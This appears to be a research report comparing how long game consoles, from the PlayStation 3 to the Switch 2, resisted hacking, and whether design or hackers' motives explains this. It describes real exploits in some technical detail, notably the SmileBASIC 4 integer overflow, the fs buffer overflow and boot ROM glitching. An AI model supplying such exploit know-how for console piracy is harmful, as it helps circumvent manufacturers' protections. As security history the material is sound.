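March 2017, 3 years and 4 months after launch, is thus the earliest defensible date for the first break. The earliest certain date is July 2024, about 10 years and 8 months after launch. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) dates two releases to that month. An altered saved game for *Warhammer: Vermintide 2*, released on 9 July, ran the hobbyists' code inside the game. On 15 July, Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, a kernel exploit that started from Game Script, an app in Microsoft's store.

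The Collateral Damage exploit worked on the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series consoles. Kirkpatrick and Brandt, in *Collateral Damage*, list three kernel versions that it targets and say the first release was meant mainly for developers. Microsoft patched the flaw, withdrew the Game Script app from the store and blocked it on consoles.

Collateral Damage counts here as first code rather than a system break, because it captured only SystemOS, the virtual machine that runs the Xbox One's apps. Games run in a separate virtual machine, and both sit above a hypervisor. GameCube programs on the Wii also had a whole compartment to themselves, and they too counted only as first code. On the PlayStation 4, by contrast, hackers captured the kernel that runs the games. De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reports one developer's statement that Collateral Damage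 was no jailbreak, because anyone in developer mode already controls the same environment. Read literally, however, the definition of a system break covers any operating system kernel, and by that reading the Xbox One would have fallen after 10 years and 8 months.

The *Vermintide 2* exploit reached the games' side. Hobbyists used it to copy decrypted game files off the console. After a system update stopped their first method, they found they could detach the running game's files and attach another game's instead. Xbox One Research describes methods for extracting games. Playing an extracted copy on an ordinary console would have needed a deeper break.

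That break came in March 2026. Pure Xbox (2026) reported that the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen had shown the attack, called Bliss, at the reverse-engineering conference RE//verse. It uses two precisely timed dips in the processor's voltage to get past the boot ROM. The technology site TechSpot describes the result as control of every layer from the boot ROM to the hypervisor, which no update can undo. The system break and the root break therefore happened at the same time, 12 years and 4 months after launch.

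The attack covers less hardware than Collateral Damage did. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) ties it to the 2013 model. In Hacker News' *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a commenter who had followed the talk said this was because Microsoft had built more protection against such disturbances into later chips. The Xbox One S, on sale since August 2016, therefore has no known system break after more than ten years. No practical break is known for any Xbox One either. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone will turn Bliss into a modchip, but none was known as of December 2026.

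### The Xbox Series X and S

Microsoft launched the Xbox Series X and S on 10 November 2020. Unofficial code first ran on them in July 2024, 3 years and 8 months after launch, through Collateral Damage, their only known public break. It gave owners less than it did on the Xbox One. Xbox One Research found that home-made apps ran on an Xbox One, but on a Series console they would install after some settings were changed and then fail to start.

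As of December 2026, nobody has publicly taken over the Series's hypervisor, its boot ROM or the system that runs its games. Its security has therefore held for just over six years so far, which makes it a censored observation. This is somewhat weak evidence that the security is strong, since the same Hacker News commenter noted that nobody had investigated the current Xbox the way Gaasedelen investigated the old one.

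### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo released the Switch worldwide on 3 March 2017, and hackers ran their own code on it within two weeks. The console had no ordinary web browser, but it had a hidden one for signing in to public Wi-Fi networks, which Nintendo had shipped with a flaw already known from the iPhone.

The Switch's system break came about 10 months after launch, when three hackers explained at the Chaos Communication Congress on 28 December 2017 how they had reached the kernel. The root break came in February 2018, 11 months after launch, when fail0verflow showed the console running Linux through a flaw in the boot ROM.

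That flaw came with the Switch's processor, a standard Nvidia chip called the Tegra X1. Its boot ROM contained a USB recovery mode for reviving dead devices. Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, a hobbyist catalogue, explains that an attacker could set the length of a copy operation in this mode and so overwrite the data that controls what the program does next. The chip had not yet locked anything at that point. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* adds that the owner has to repeat the attack over USB every time the console starts.

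fail0verflow was not alone in finding the flaw. Kate Temkin, who called her version Fusée Gelée, had warned Nvidia and Nintendo and was holding back the details. Palumbo, in *Nintendo Switch Hack Released Alongside Linux Port*, reports that a leak on 23 April forced the hackers to publish early. By then, according to Warren, in *Nintendo's Switch can be hacked to run custom apps and games*, at least 14 million vulnerable consoles were in use. In June 2018 a group called Team Xecuter began selling a kit that let ordinary owners play copied games. That was the practical break, 15 months after launch.

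Nintendo corrected the chip in newly made consoles from the middle of 2018 and moved to a revised processor in August 2019. Team Xecuter was selling modchips for the revised console in 2020, roughly a year after that console went on sale. LineageOS, a version of Android that hobbyists have adapted to the Switch, can be installed on many unmodified early consoles but needs a modchip on the later ones.

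### The PlayStation 5

Sony launched the PlayStation 5 on 12 November 2020. A year later the researcher Andy Nguyen posted a picture of one displaying a hidden debugging menu, but he did not explain how he had reached it, and a picture alone is too little evidence to count as first code. He reached that milestone in June 2022, 19 months after launch, when he presented a chain of flaws in the software that plays Blu-ray discs.

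On 3 October 2022 SpecterDev released a PlayStation 5 kernel exploit for firmware up to 4.51, so the system break came 1 year and 11 months after launch. The console's hypervisor still prevented changes to the kernel's code, and hobbyists did not get copied games running until sometime in 2023, between 2½ and 3 years after launch. In October 2024 SpecterDev published a hypervisor bypass, but only for the oldest firmware.

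Sony may never be able to close one entry point into the PlayStation 4 and 5. Both consoles run some PlayStation 2 games in an emulator, and PSDevWiki, a hobbyist reference site, lists an escape from the emulator, discovered by CTurt, as unpatchable in theory, completely reliable and independent of the firmware version. The escape gives an attacker control of only the emulator, so they still need a new kernel flaw each time Sony fixes the last one.

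Such flaws kept turning up in 2026. *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026) reported on 4 September that a hacker called Jordy had found two memory-handling flaws affecting firmware up to 13.60. Jordy had reported them to HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for such finds, but somebody else had already done so, and Jordy announced a public release instead of receiving a payment. The article suggested that the PlayStation 5 "might finally be getting jailbroken", six years after launch. By this report's definition, its first break came four years earlier.

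The same article's more serious mistake was to compare the coming release with Fusée Gelée. Fusée Gelée attacked a boot ROM, whereas Jordy's flaws were in software that Sony could update. *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here, But Think Twice* (Harper, 2026) reported that a jailbreak for many firmware versions had arrived by the end of September. Sony soon released an update. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (TechSpot, 2026) calls the jailbreak that the update was meant to block Relapse. It also reports that in October a developer demonstrated an apparent kernel exploit for that update, version 14.10, but kept it private. Sony has since released version 14.20.

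The PlayStation 5 has no known root break. Some keys from its boot ROM leaked at the end of 2025. They let people decrypt Sony's start-up software but not sign a replacement for it.

### The Switch 2 and ns2jb

scudo005, in *Switch 2 things that happened*, a hobbyist's timeline, gives the Switch 2's worldwide launch as 5 June 2025. One day later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch*, David Buchanan showed a ROP exploit that drew a checkerboard on the screen. Notebookcheck reported his own caveat that it could not run native code. It still counts as first code, and it is a good example of how little that can mean.

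For sixteen months nobody publicly got much further. When a rumour of a major flaw spread in spring 2026, developers quoted in *Nintendo Switch 2 Hack Still Years Away* (Sabi, 2026) said a real hack could take years. In July the developer Gezine unveiled an exploit that worked offline on every firmware version. According to Notebookcheck's *Switch 2*, it stayed inside the sandbox, the restricted area where the console runs each app.

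On 22 October 2026, less than six months after the forecast that a break would take years, Sammy Hajhamid released ns2jb. In *jailbreaking the switch 2*, Hajhamid (2026) says it is, to his knowledge, the first exploit of its kind for the console. He worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and began by building a rig that would let Codex operate the hardware unattended. Two remote-control devices sent button presses to an original Switch and a Switch 2 and returned the picture from each. The Switch 2's power button had to be pressed after every crash, so he added a Bluetooth gadget, made for flicking light switches, to press it.

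Codex first targeted WebKit, the software inside the console's browser. It reported that it had diverted the program's flow, but three protections kept it from making use of this. The console can run the browser's code but not read it, which hides the code fragments that a ROP attack needs. It also requires a cryptographic signature on the addresses it jumps to, and it checks that each jump leads to the right kind of function. Hajhamid left Codex working on this as a secondary effort.

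His own idea was to attack through a game made for the original Switch, because such games are less likely to have these protections and the 2018 root break lets anyone decrypt and read their code. He chose *SmileBASIC 4*, in which players write programs in BASIC. Hackers had already used an earlier edition to break into the 3DS.

Codex found an arithmetic error in the game's BASIC interpreter. When a player deletes items from a list, the interpreter adds the starting position to the number of items and checks that the sum does not exceed the list's length. It stores the sum in 32 bits, where anything above 2,147,483,647 turns negative. In Hajhamid's example, the player deletes 1,073,741,823 items from a list of four, starting at position 1,610,612,736. The sum becomes negative, so it is less than four and the check passes. The copying step that follows also wraps round, and copies in the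 eight bytes stored just before the list. Those bytes hold a memory address, which the interpreter then treats as the length of a piece of text. Because the address is a huge number, the program can read and write far outside the text's real bounds. Codex developed this into a ROP exploit on the original Switch, and the exploit then worked on the Switch 2.

The next target was one of the sysmodules, the separate services that make up most of the Switch 2's operating system. Several Codex instances targeted the audio and wireless services. Hajhamid looked at the file-system service, `fs`, because on the original Switch it can provide decrypted code belonging to other programs. `fs` copies certain file paths containing a backslash into a 769-byte buffer without checking that they fit, which is a very old type of flaw.

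Press accounts differ on how much of this Codex did. TechSpot's subheading credits it with the "heavy lifting", and the article states that Codex first jailbroke the console through WebKit. Hajhamid's post contradicts the second claim. He set Codex the goal of getting code running without his help, but it did not succeed, and the jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial effort. Codex did build the demonstration by itself in a day, a version of *Mario Kart World* with characters such as Cinnamoroll added as racers. A fair summary is that a skilled person picked the targets and the agent did much of the searching and exploit-writing.

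ns2jb lets an owner run native code with the privileges of the ordinary sysmodules and of `fs`. That is enough to run homebrew, modify Switch 2 games and copy saved games, which remain encrypted according to Gaming Reinvented's *ns2jb Switch 2 Jailbreak Released* (2026). It is not enough to run copied games, as Parreno (2026) points out in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*. The owner has to run the exploit again after every restart, with a computer attached.

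It also gives no control of the kernel, so by the definition used here the Switch 2 had no system break in its first 18 months. A comparable overflow on the PlayStation 4 could have given control of the whole console, because its file-system code is part of the kernel, whereas the Switch 2 overflow exposed only one of many services. Under a looser definition that counts modifying a current game as a system break, the Switch 2 held for 16½ months.

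Nintendo reacted quickly. *SmileBASIC 4* disappeared from the online shop in the United States and Europe almost as soon as ns2jb came out, though TechSpot still found the Japanese edition on sale. Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*, reported on 10 November that firmware 23.5.0 had apparently closed the hole, and Walker (2026), in *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One*, reported the patch the same day. According to the hacker OatmealDome, quoted by Doolan, *SmileBASIC* and *Civilization VII* remain exploitable, but an attacker can no longer "escape" from the game into the system. The exploit had worked on the current firmware for 19 days, and it still works on consoles that have not been updated.

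No modchip is known to have jailbroken the Switch 2, although *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip* (Harper, 2026) implies an earlier jailbreak that used one. The phrase may be a carry-over from the original Switch, whose later models do need a modchip. The closest thing to one for the Switch 2 is the MIG, a cartridge that imitates a genuine game card. In June 2025 it ran copied games for the original Switch on the Switch 2, and Nintendo began banning consoles that used it the same month. The copies were exact, so no unapproved code ran, and the MIG did not play Switch 2 games.

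The table uses the stricter choices above. A break in a compatibility mode counts only as first code, and a system break must compromise the kernel that runs the console's games, or something deeper. "None" means none was publicly known by 5 December 2026.

| Console and first sale | First code | System break | What fell in the system break | Root break | Practical break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
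| Nintendo 3DS, 26 February 2011 | days (DS mode) | about 2½ years | kernel, through the settings program | 5 years 10 months | about 2½ years |
| PlayStation Vita, 17 December 2011 | about 3 months (PSP mode) | 4 years 7 months | kernel, through the browser | 7 years | 4 years 7 months |
| Wii U, 18 November 2012 | weeks (Wii mode) | 13 months | main and security processors | 11 years at most | about 2¾ years |
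| PlayStation 4, 15 November 2013 | 11 months | 2 years 1½ months | kernel, through the browser | none | 4 years 2 months |
| Xbox One, 22 November 2013 | between 3 years 4 months and 10 years 8 months | 12 years 4 months (2013 model only) | boot ROM, by voltage glitching | 12 years 4 months (2013 model only) | none |
| Nintendo Switch, 3 March 2017 | under 2 weeks | about 10 months | kernel | 11 months | 15 months |
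| Xbox Series X and S, 10 November 2020 | 3 years 8 months | none in 6 years | – | none | none |
| PlayStation 5, 12 November 2020 | 19 months | 1 year 11 months | kernel | none | 2½ to 3 years |
| Switch 2, 5 June 2025 | 1 day | none in 18 months (ns2jb: 16½ months) | – | none | none for its own games |

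## The view that better design buys time

Michael Steil concluded from his table that hackers need longer to break a better security system. In *Playstation 3 Hacking* he calls this correlation "pretty clear" but allows two exceptions. The GameCube had weak security but lasted a year because many hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. The PlayStation 3 lasted more than three years because Sony let owners run Linux, which left hackers little reason to attack it. Both exceptions depend on what hackers wanted, so Steil held a limited form of the view: design determines the time to first break once enough people are trying.

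Tony Chen of Microsoft presented the Xbox One's first six years as his team's achievement and offered to explain how they did it. His Microsoft staff page, *Tony Chen*, describes the Xbox One as the only console with such a long record of upholding security. The Xbox One lasted 12 years and 4 months, longer than any other console with a known system break, compared with 4 years and 7 months for the PlayStation Vita. But the length of the record does not show that engineering was the reason for it.

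People outside Microsoft have reached similar conclusions. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) reviewed the modchips for the first two Xboxes in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards, and blamed most of them on mistakes in design and implementation. They knew of no modchip for the Xbox One, and credited this to its strong architecture and careful construction.

### Fourteen features on four consoles

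Testing this view requires some measure of how good a design is. In their 2010 talk, bushing and colleagues listed fourteen security features and marked which of them each of four consoles had. The table below reproduces their marks and adds each feature's purpose, the totals and the time to a system break.

| Feature | What it is for | Xbox | Wii | Xbox 360 | PlayStation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
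| Boot ROM inside a chip | The owner cannot replace the first code | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Key storage inside the chip | The owner cannot read keys from outside memory | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Public-key signatures | The console can check approval but cannot forge it | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Chain of trust | Each start-up stage checks the next | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Keys unique to each console | A key from one console does not open another | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
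| Signed programs | The console checks a program before running it | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Security coprocessor | A separate processor handles keys and checks | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Fully encrypted and signed discs | Nobody can change a single file in a game | – | ✓ | – | – |
| Encrypted storage | The owner cannot read the internal drive or flash memory | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Signed storage | The owner cannot alter its contents either | – | ✓ | – | – |
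| Encrypted and hashed memory | Tapping or disturbing the memory connection gains nothing | – | – | ✓ | – |
| Hypervisor | A layer beneath the operating system supervises it | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Separate user and kernel modes | A hijacked game does not control the operating system | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Fuses against old versions | The owner cannot go back to flawed software | – | – | ✓ | – |
| **Number of features** | | **4** | **8** | **9** | **9** |
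| **Time to system break** | | **7–9 months** | **14 months** | **13 months** | **3 years 2 months** |

The totals depend partly on who counts. According to the Chaos Communication Congress transcript, the speakers gave the Wii no tick for a chain of trust because the console checks signatures when installing software but not when running it. They gave the PlayStation 3 no tick for key storage inside the chip because its version did not work very well. Yet they ticked its encrypted storage and explained moments later that it was already useless. Steil's table, unlike theirs, credits the PlayStation 3 with fuses.

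Counting security features gives the design view weak support. The original Xbox had the fewest and was broken soonest after launch. But the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3 both had nine, and the PlayStation 3 lasted almost three times as long. The Wii had one feature fewer than the Xbox 360 and lasted a month longer. The rank correlation between features and time to first break is about 0.63, which could easily arise by chance with only four consoles.

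Individual features explain more than the total does. Only the Xbox 360 encrypted and hashed its memory, which the speakers say defeats a class of hardware attacks. The tweezer attack on the Wii and George Hotz's circuit on the PlayStation 3 both interfered with memory, and neither should have worked on the protected part of an Xbox 360's memory. The hackers who broke that console had to exploit a mistake in its software.

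### What happened to the PlayStation 3's nine features

fail0verflow spent most of the 2010 talk crossing features off the PlayStation 3's column. The console encrypted its hard drive, for example, but used the same key and the same starting value for every sector. An owner could copy a film onto the console, watch which sectors changed, and paste any other encrypted part of the drive over them. When the owner read the film back, the console handed over the other data, decrypted.

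The speakers said its hypervisor was meant for running several operating systems side by side rather than for security, which is why taking control of the kernel had been enough to run copied games. The kernel was easier to take over because it did not stop the processor from running data as code, a protection that was common by 2010.

Sony had also counted on attackers being unable to read its software, since only the isolated coprocessor could decrypt it. But the coprocessor decrypted whatever the kernel passed to it, so fail0verflow used a kernel it had taken over to decrypt almost everything without having any of the keys. The group could then read the code and look for flaws in the loaders.

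Sony's way of retiring flawed loaders did not work either. One speaker said that "as soon as we break one loader, we break it forever". The console read its start-up software from flash memory and ran it, then read it all again to check that the versions were current. An attacker could supply an old, flawed version for the first reading and the current one for the second, so the flawed version would still run.

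The signature system was the last feature to fail, because Sony kept reusing the same random number. For comparison, fail0verflow showed the code it used to sign updates to its Homebrew Channel, which used the same type of signature but fetched a new random number each time.

By the end the speakers had dismissed six of the nine features. They said only the boot ROM and the separation of user and kernel modes were left, and called these "not exactly high-tech security features". They left out the per-console keys, which by their own account still helped protect a few loaders that nobody had read out. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reported that the PlayStation 3, the last of the three consoles of its generation to be broken, was now thought to be the most vulnerable.

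### Features, design and implementation

The PlayStation 3's security had faults in both its implementation and its design. Reusing the random number was an implementation error, since the signature method is sound and Sony's code did not follow it. Copying a list without checking its length was another. But the hypervisor worked as its makers intended. They had not designed it to check which code could run, which is a design fault. Design faults and implementation errors can't be distinguished from a list of security features, because it records only that a hypervisor exists.

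In *Requirements Framework for Video Game Console Security*, a set of slides from the University of Waterloo in Canada, Tsang argues that most exploits come from oversights in implementing security requirements, not from the requirements themselves. He starts with five basic requirements, such as checking a program's signature before running it, and expands the list to fifteen by examining five past hacks. He rates seven as easy to meet and three as hard: isolating games, isolating the kernel beneath a hypervisor, and auditing firmware from outside suppliers. Because most exploits come from implementation, he writes, a console that met all fifteen could still be hacked.

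Tsang does not count exploits to support this, and his own five cases suggest the opposite. He treats each as evidence of a missing requirement. For example, the PSP entered service mode with any battery that had the right serial number, so he adds a requirement that service modes use cryptographic keys. The Switch best fits his conclusion because its boot ROM had a plain programming error, but even there he adds a requirement to audit the supplier's firmware. If every error can be recast as a missing requirement, the distinction between the two depends on how detailed the requirements are.

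Nintendo's Wii U had more security features than the Wii, but they did not delay its first break. According to *Console Hacking 2013* (comex, marcan42 and svenpeter42, 2013), the main processor now had its own boot ROM, the console checked signatures when it launched a program as well as when it installed one, and a proper operating system kept programs apart.

However, the boot ROM checked the signature on a piece of start-up code, decrypted the code in ordinary memory and only then jumped to it. The security processor could still write to that memory, and the hackers could run their own code on that processor in the Wii U's Wii mode. They waited until the first instruction had been decrypted and overwrote it. "This is a major design flaw", comex and colleagues wrote. "It's not even an exploit." According to their slides, they read the main processor's boot ROM after 8 days and the security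 processor's after 14. The Wii U's public system break came after 13 months, a month sooner than the Wii's.

### Depth as a limit on what one error costs

A supporter of the design view can accept all of this and reply that the depth of a console's security depends on how much an attacker gains from one mistake, not on how many features it has. On the PlayStation 3, control of the kernel let attackers run copied games immediately. It also let them use the coprocessor to decrypt the loaders' code, where they found a flaw that they used to get keys, and the keys exposed the signatures. The speakers estimated that breaking 20% of the security gave an attacker 100% of what Sony wanted to prevent.

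Suppose, to use an invented figure, that attackers have a 30% chance each year of finding a usable flaw in any given layer. If a flaw in any one of three layers is enough, the chance of a break that year is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If attackers need flaws in all three at the same time, it is 0.3³, or just under 3%. Three layers can therefore make a console weaker or much stronger than a single layer would.

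The low figure holds only if breaking one layer does not help with the next, which was untrue of the PlayStation 3. The maker must also be able to repair a broken layer so that attackers lose what they had gained. Otherwise they can collect flaws one at a time over many years. Xbox 360 owners got lasting use out of a single flawed kernel because hackers kept finding ways to restore it after Microsoft had patched it.

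### How the Xbox One is built

Microsoft designed the Xbox One to meet both conditions. Chen explained how at two conferences in October 2019, and the firmware company 3mdeb published notes on one of the talks.

According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that owners would probe and manipulate every pin on the board. It trusted only the inside of the main chip, whose 28-nanometre features would cost more to tamper with than a pirate could save on games. The exception was the disc drive, which had been a serious weakness on the Xbox 360. Harrison and colleagues recount that owners could get the secret key out of some drives by forcing the tray half open with the power disconnected. When Microsoft tied a write-protection pin to ground inside a chip's package, hackers drilled into the package and cut the wire.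 The Xbox One's drive checks its own firmware before running it.

**The design treats flash memory, disks and main memory as hostile.** The processor encrypts data before it leaves the chip and checks what comes back. When the owner starts a game, the processor decrypts it and immediately encrypts it again with a different key before writing it to main memory. On the original Xbox, by contrast, Andrew Huang was able to read a key off the circuit board.

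The Xbox One starts its security processor first. 3mdeb's notes describe this processor as a separate chip, but Harrison and colleagues place it inside the main chip, as a core with private connections to the main processor and to the circuit that encrypts memory. On the Xbox 360, the main processor could read important secrets, so anyone who took it over could too. On the Xbox One, only the security processor handles them. According to *Bootloaders*, a page by Emily and tuxuser on the Xbox One Research site, the security processor runs its boot ROM and then two further stages from flash memory, decrypting later stages and checking the console's certificates and fuses along the way. It then hands over to a loader that starts the rest of the machine and, eventually, the operating system.

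**Each key exists only at the stage that needs it.** Special registers record a hash of every start-up stage. The most valuable key, which is common to all consoles, is available only to the boot ROM and disappears before the next stage runs. 3mdeb found the scheme very similar to RIoT, a Microsoft design for small connected devices. In schemes of that family, a stage calculates the next stage's key from its own key and a hash of the next stage's code:

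K₂ = f(K₁, hash of stage 2)

Here f is a function that nobody can run backwards. Stage 1 erases K₁ before stage 2 starts, so an attacker who takes over stage 2 finds K₂ but not K₁. When the maker repairs stage 2, its hash changes, which changes K₂, and the attacker can't calculate the new K₂ without K₁.

**Fuses block old versions.** As on the Xbox 360, a console that has taken an update will not start the software it replaced. The keys also change. *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of Markus Gaasedelen's RE//verse talk, describes a "morphing key tree" that prevents anyone from using an exploit for one version to decrypt or run later updates and games. Bringing back a flawed version would therefore be much less useful than it was on the Xbox 360.

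**Each software layer can be replaced after a breach.** The hypervisor runs games, system functions and hardware drivers in separate virtual machines. Each has its own memory key, so anything one writes is nonsense when another reads it. This is also meant to stop attackers from using a flaw in a game or the operating system to make the hypervisor use unencrypted memory, as the 2006 attack on the Xbox 360 did. Microsoft ships the system software as read-only images. The console checks them at start-up, and an update replaces them whole. According to 3mdeb, a cold start therefore returns the console to a trusted state. The abstract calls the kernel, hypervisor and other layers above the boot ROM "disposable".

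### How the design held up

Two attacks in 2024 tested the separation between layers. Collateral Damage never got from the apps' virtual machine to the games or the hypervisor, and the hobbyists who got in through *Vermintide 2* could copy games but not play the copies on an ordinary console. On the PlayStation 3, control of one kernel was enough for piracy. The 2024 attacks are better evidence for the design view than the twelve years are, because Microsoft had described the separation in advance and it worked as described when attackers got into one layer.

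The boot ROM was the only part of the Xbox One's design that Microsoft could neither update nor put another layer beneath, so its engineers made it unusually strong. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* (2026) describes about 19 kilobytes of code, two different signature checks and several defences against glitching. The original Xbox's boot ROM had 512 bytes, and Harrison and colleagues think this shortage of space is probably why Microsoft picked such a poor hash for its revised version.

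Gaasedelen's attack took over the boot ROM before it had calculated any keys or checked any signatures. Every key is derived after that point, so the attacker can decrypt every later stage. Semiconductor Engineering nevertheless concludes that the console "was not poorly designed". That seems right to the extent that nobody publicly showed a way in for twelve years, and doing so took a physical attack on the deepest layer.

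The result is awkward for Harrison and colleagues, who had found no modchip attacks on the Xbox One and attributed this to good architecture, carefully implemented. Their framework can accommodate the result because it classes glitching as an implementation error that undermines the checking of stored programs. But if every successful attack counts as proof of bad implementation, no attack can be evidence against the architecture. The claim can be tested only if its supporters identify the good designs beforehand.

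Attackers have sometimes praised a console's security design. The programme note for a Chaos Communication Congress talk on the PlayStation Vita calls it "a surprisingly solid device security-wise" and credits Sony with learning from earlier mistakes. The Vita lasted longer than any console before it, but it also sold poorly, so a shortage of interested hackers would explain its long run equally well.

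The PlayStation 4 and PlayStation 5 fit this view least well. They came out seven and fourteen years after the PlayStation 3, and Sony had good reason to avoid repeating that console's mistakes. Yet both had a system break after about two years, while the PlayStation 3 lasted more than three despite its idle hypervisor and repeated random number.

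## The view that attackers' interest decides

Michael Steil argued that the PlayStation 3 went unhacked for so long because Sony let its owners run Linux. In *Playstation 3 Hacking* he wrote that hackers break consoles to run Linux and homebrew, and that piracy follows as a side effect. On this view, a maker that allows Linux removes most of the reason to attack its console, even if the security is poor. Steil wrote that if Sony had kept Linux, the PlayStation 3 would have been the first system that nobody ever hacked.

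His evidence was the motives column in his table, which in 2007 listed Linux or homebrew for ten of the twelve devices. For five of the consoles, he listed piracy as a consequence of the hack.

Steil also thought that Microsoft had helped its attackers by relying on a single security system. His 2005 slides on the original Xbox list four threats it had to stop: copied games, unlicensed games, Linux, and homebrew media players and browsers that would compete with Microsoft's own. Pirates, unlicensed publishers, free-software developers and hobbyists had different aims, but they all needed the same break and could work on it together. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and Steil believed this kept free-software developers from attacking that console and delayed its first break.

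The dates also fit Steil's claim that hackers neglected the GameCube until they had finished with the Xbox, since they broke the GameCube about half a year after the Xbox. But the release date of the online game they used to break in could explain the timing instead, since the game had been on sale for only about four months.

### Linux on the PlayStation 3

Sony at first encouraged people to program the PlayStation 3. Siliconera quotes Phil Harrison, then a senior Sony executive, saying in 2007 that he fully supported game development at home. The slim model of September 2009 dropped the Linux option. Slashdot's *Game Over For Sony and Open Source?* quotes Sony's explanation that the slim was redesigned to cut costs, with many changed components, and that supporting Linux would have required Sony to keep maintaining the hypervisor drivers it relied on.

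Sony then removed Linux from the older models too. Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) announced that an update on 1 April would disable the feature because of "security concerns". Owners who refused the update lost access to online play. According to OSNews' *Sony Does 180 Removes Other OS* (2010), Sony had said only a few weeks earlier that the feature would stay.

The PlayStation 3 had been open to Linux for 2 years and 10 months without a system break when the slim model appeared. George Hotz beat the hypervisor 4 months later. The PSJailbreak USB device came 11 months after the slim model, and fail0verflow's attack on the signatures came after about 15. fail0verflow counted from the slim model to get the 12-month figure in its talk. But Hotz's attack was already a system break, so counting the same way would give only 4 months.

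Some commenters under Steil's post disputed that the loss of Linux had motivated Hotz, pointing out that he began before anyone knew Sony would remove it from the older consoles. Steil replied that Hotz began after the slim came out and was looking for flaws that the slim would share. Both sides are right about the dates. Hotz said the work took five weeks, and Hackaday's *ps3 hacked* (2010) reported his success on 24 January, so he must have started around mid-December 2009, three months after the slim came out and more than three months before Sony's announcement about the older consoles.

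The April removal therefore cannot have caused the first break. Sony most likely removed Linux because of the break, since Hotz had run his attack from Linux. Only the slim model could have provoked him, and there is little evidence that it did. A reader of OSNews' *once impenetrable ps3 cracked wide open* noted that Hotz had attacked an older console, on which Linux still worked, and concluded that he cared only about piracy. Another replied that somebody had donated that console to him a year earlier, so he might well have started when he heard about the slim. This second reader also reported that Hotz said he did it simply to do it.

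The removal of Linux in April did have an effect. Hotz promised to restore it and within a week announced modified firmware that kept it. OSNews reported his warning to Sony that it was "potentially turning 100000+ legit users into 'hackers'". One of Steil's defenders predicted in the comments that people trying to bring Linux back would break all of the console's security, including the isolated coprocessor. fail0verflow's talk that December nearly fulfilled this prediction.

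A GamesIndustry.biz columnist accepted about half of the argument. He doubted that nobody had been trying before 2009, because modchips were a big business and many people who crack consoles want money. But he thought the most talented hackers had mostly stayed away while Linux was available, and that those who had tried were not good enough. Sony might have gained four years without piracy by tolerating a feature that few people used.

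A commenter on Hacker News offered a third explanation. Linux gave hackers an obvious place to start, so for years they attacked the hypervisor from there, but it turned out to be strong. The system that ran the games was much easier to break into over USB, and taking it over was enough for piracy. If this is right, the break was delayed because Linux drew hackers to the harder target, rather than by a lack of interest. The early hack that got around the limit on graphics shows that at least some people were attacking from Linux well before the slim model.

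This is a single case, and several things changed within a year, so it can't settle the question. Removing Linux probably did bring forward the attack on the signatures, because fail0verflow was a skilled group with a record of wanting Linux, and its members said the removal had annoyed them. The argument is much weaker for Hotz's attack, which is the one that counts for the main measure.

### Homebrew or piracy

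The games industry rejects the idea that piracy is a side effect of console hacking. The Entertainment Software Association (2012), which represents the console makers and most large American publishers, opposed a request to the US Copyright Office to legalise hacking consoles for homebrew. It argued that the vast majority of users hacked their consoles mainly for piracy, and that installing Linux took exactly the same steps as installing copied games. It called the hobbyists a "relatively infinitesimal contingent" who had plenty of other computers to program.

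This claim is about users, whereas Steil's was about the people who find the hacks. *Outlaw Community Innovations* (Schulz and Wagner, 2008) has the best data on both groups. In spring 2005, Schulz and Wagner surveyed visitors to two websites for people who modified the original Xbox and received 2,256 responses. About 20% of respondents had contributed their own code, and the rest only used what others had made.

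| | Had written code | Only used it |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the fun of hacking as important or very important | 78.1% | 63.4% |
| Rated playing pirated games as important or very important | 57.8% | 66.1% |

Both differences are statistically significant and in the direction Steil would expect. But more than half of the people who wrote code also cared about playing pirated games, which he would not expect. Respondents owned about 53 games on average, of which only 13 were originals. Almost 95% had also installed Xbox Media Center, a homebrew program for playing films and music, so most of them evidently wanted both pirated games and homebrew.

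The survey has two weaknesses for this purpose. One of the two websites belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, so Linux users were probably overrepresented. Also, only 22% of those who wrote code, about 100 people, had worked on security hacks or tools, and writing a media player is very different from breaking a boot ROM.

Hackers' actions are better evidence of their motives than their statements. Steil's Xbox Linux Project had a working attack through saved games in January 2003. Its members contacted Microsoft and offered to help close the holes quietly in return for a way to run Linux. Microsoft ignored them, and they waited until July to release the attack, with code that blocked everything except Linux.

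The Wii's hackers also tried to keep their work from helping pirates. According to bushing (2010), in *of homebrew and “trusted computing” / antipiracy*, Team Twiizers released only the part of its work that ran programs on the main processor, and withheld the signature flaw, which would have helped pirates more. Others later found the flaw on their own. The group also scrambled its installer's code to make it harder to reuse for pirated games. By May 2010 bushing had lost interest in these efforts. They had not deterred pirates, and Nintendo had fixed the group's exploits faster than anything else.

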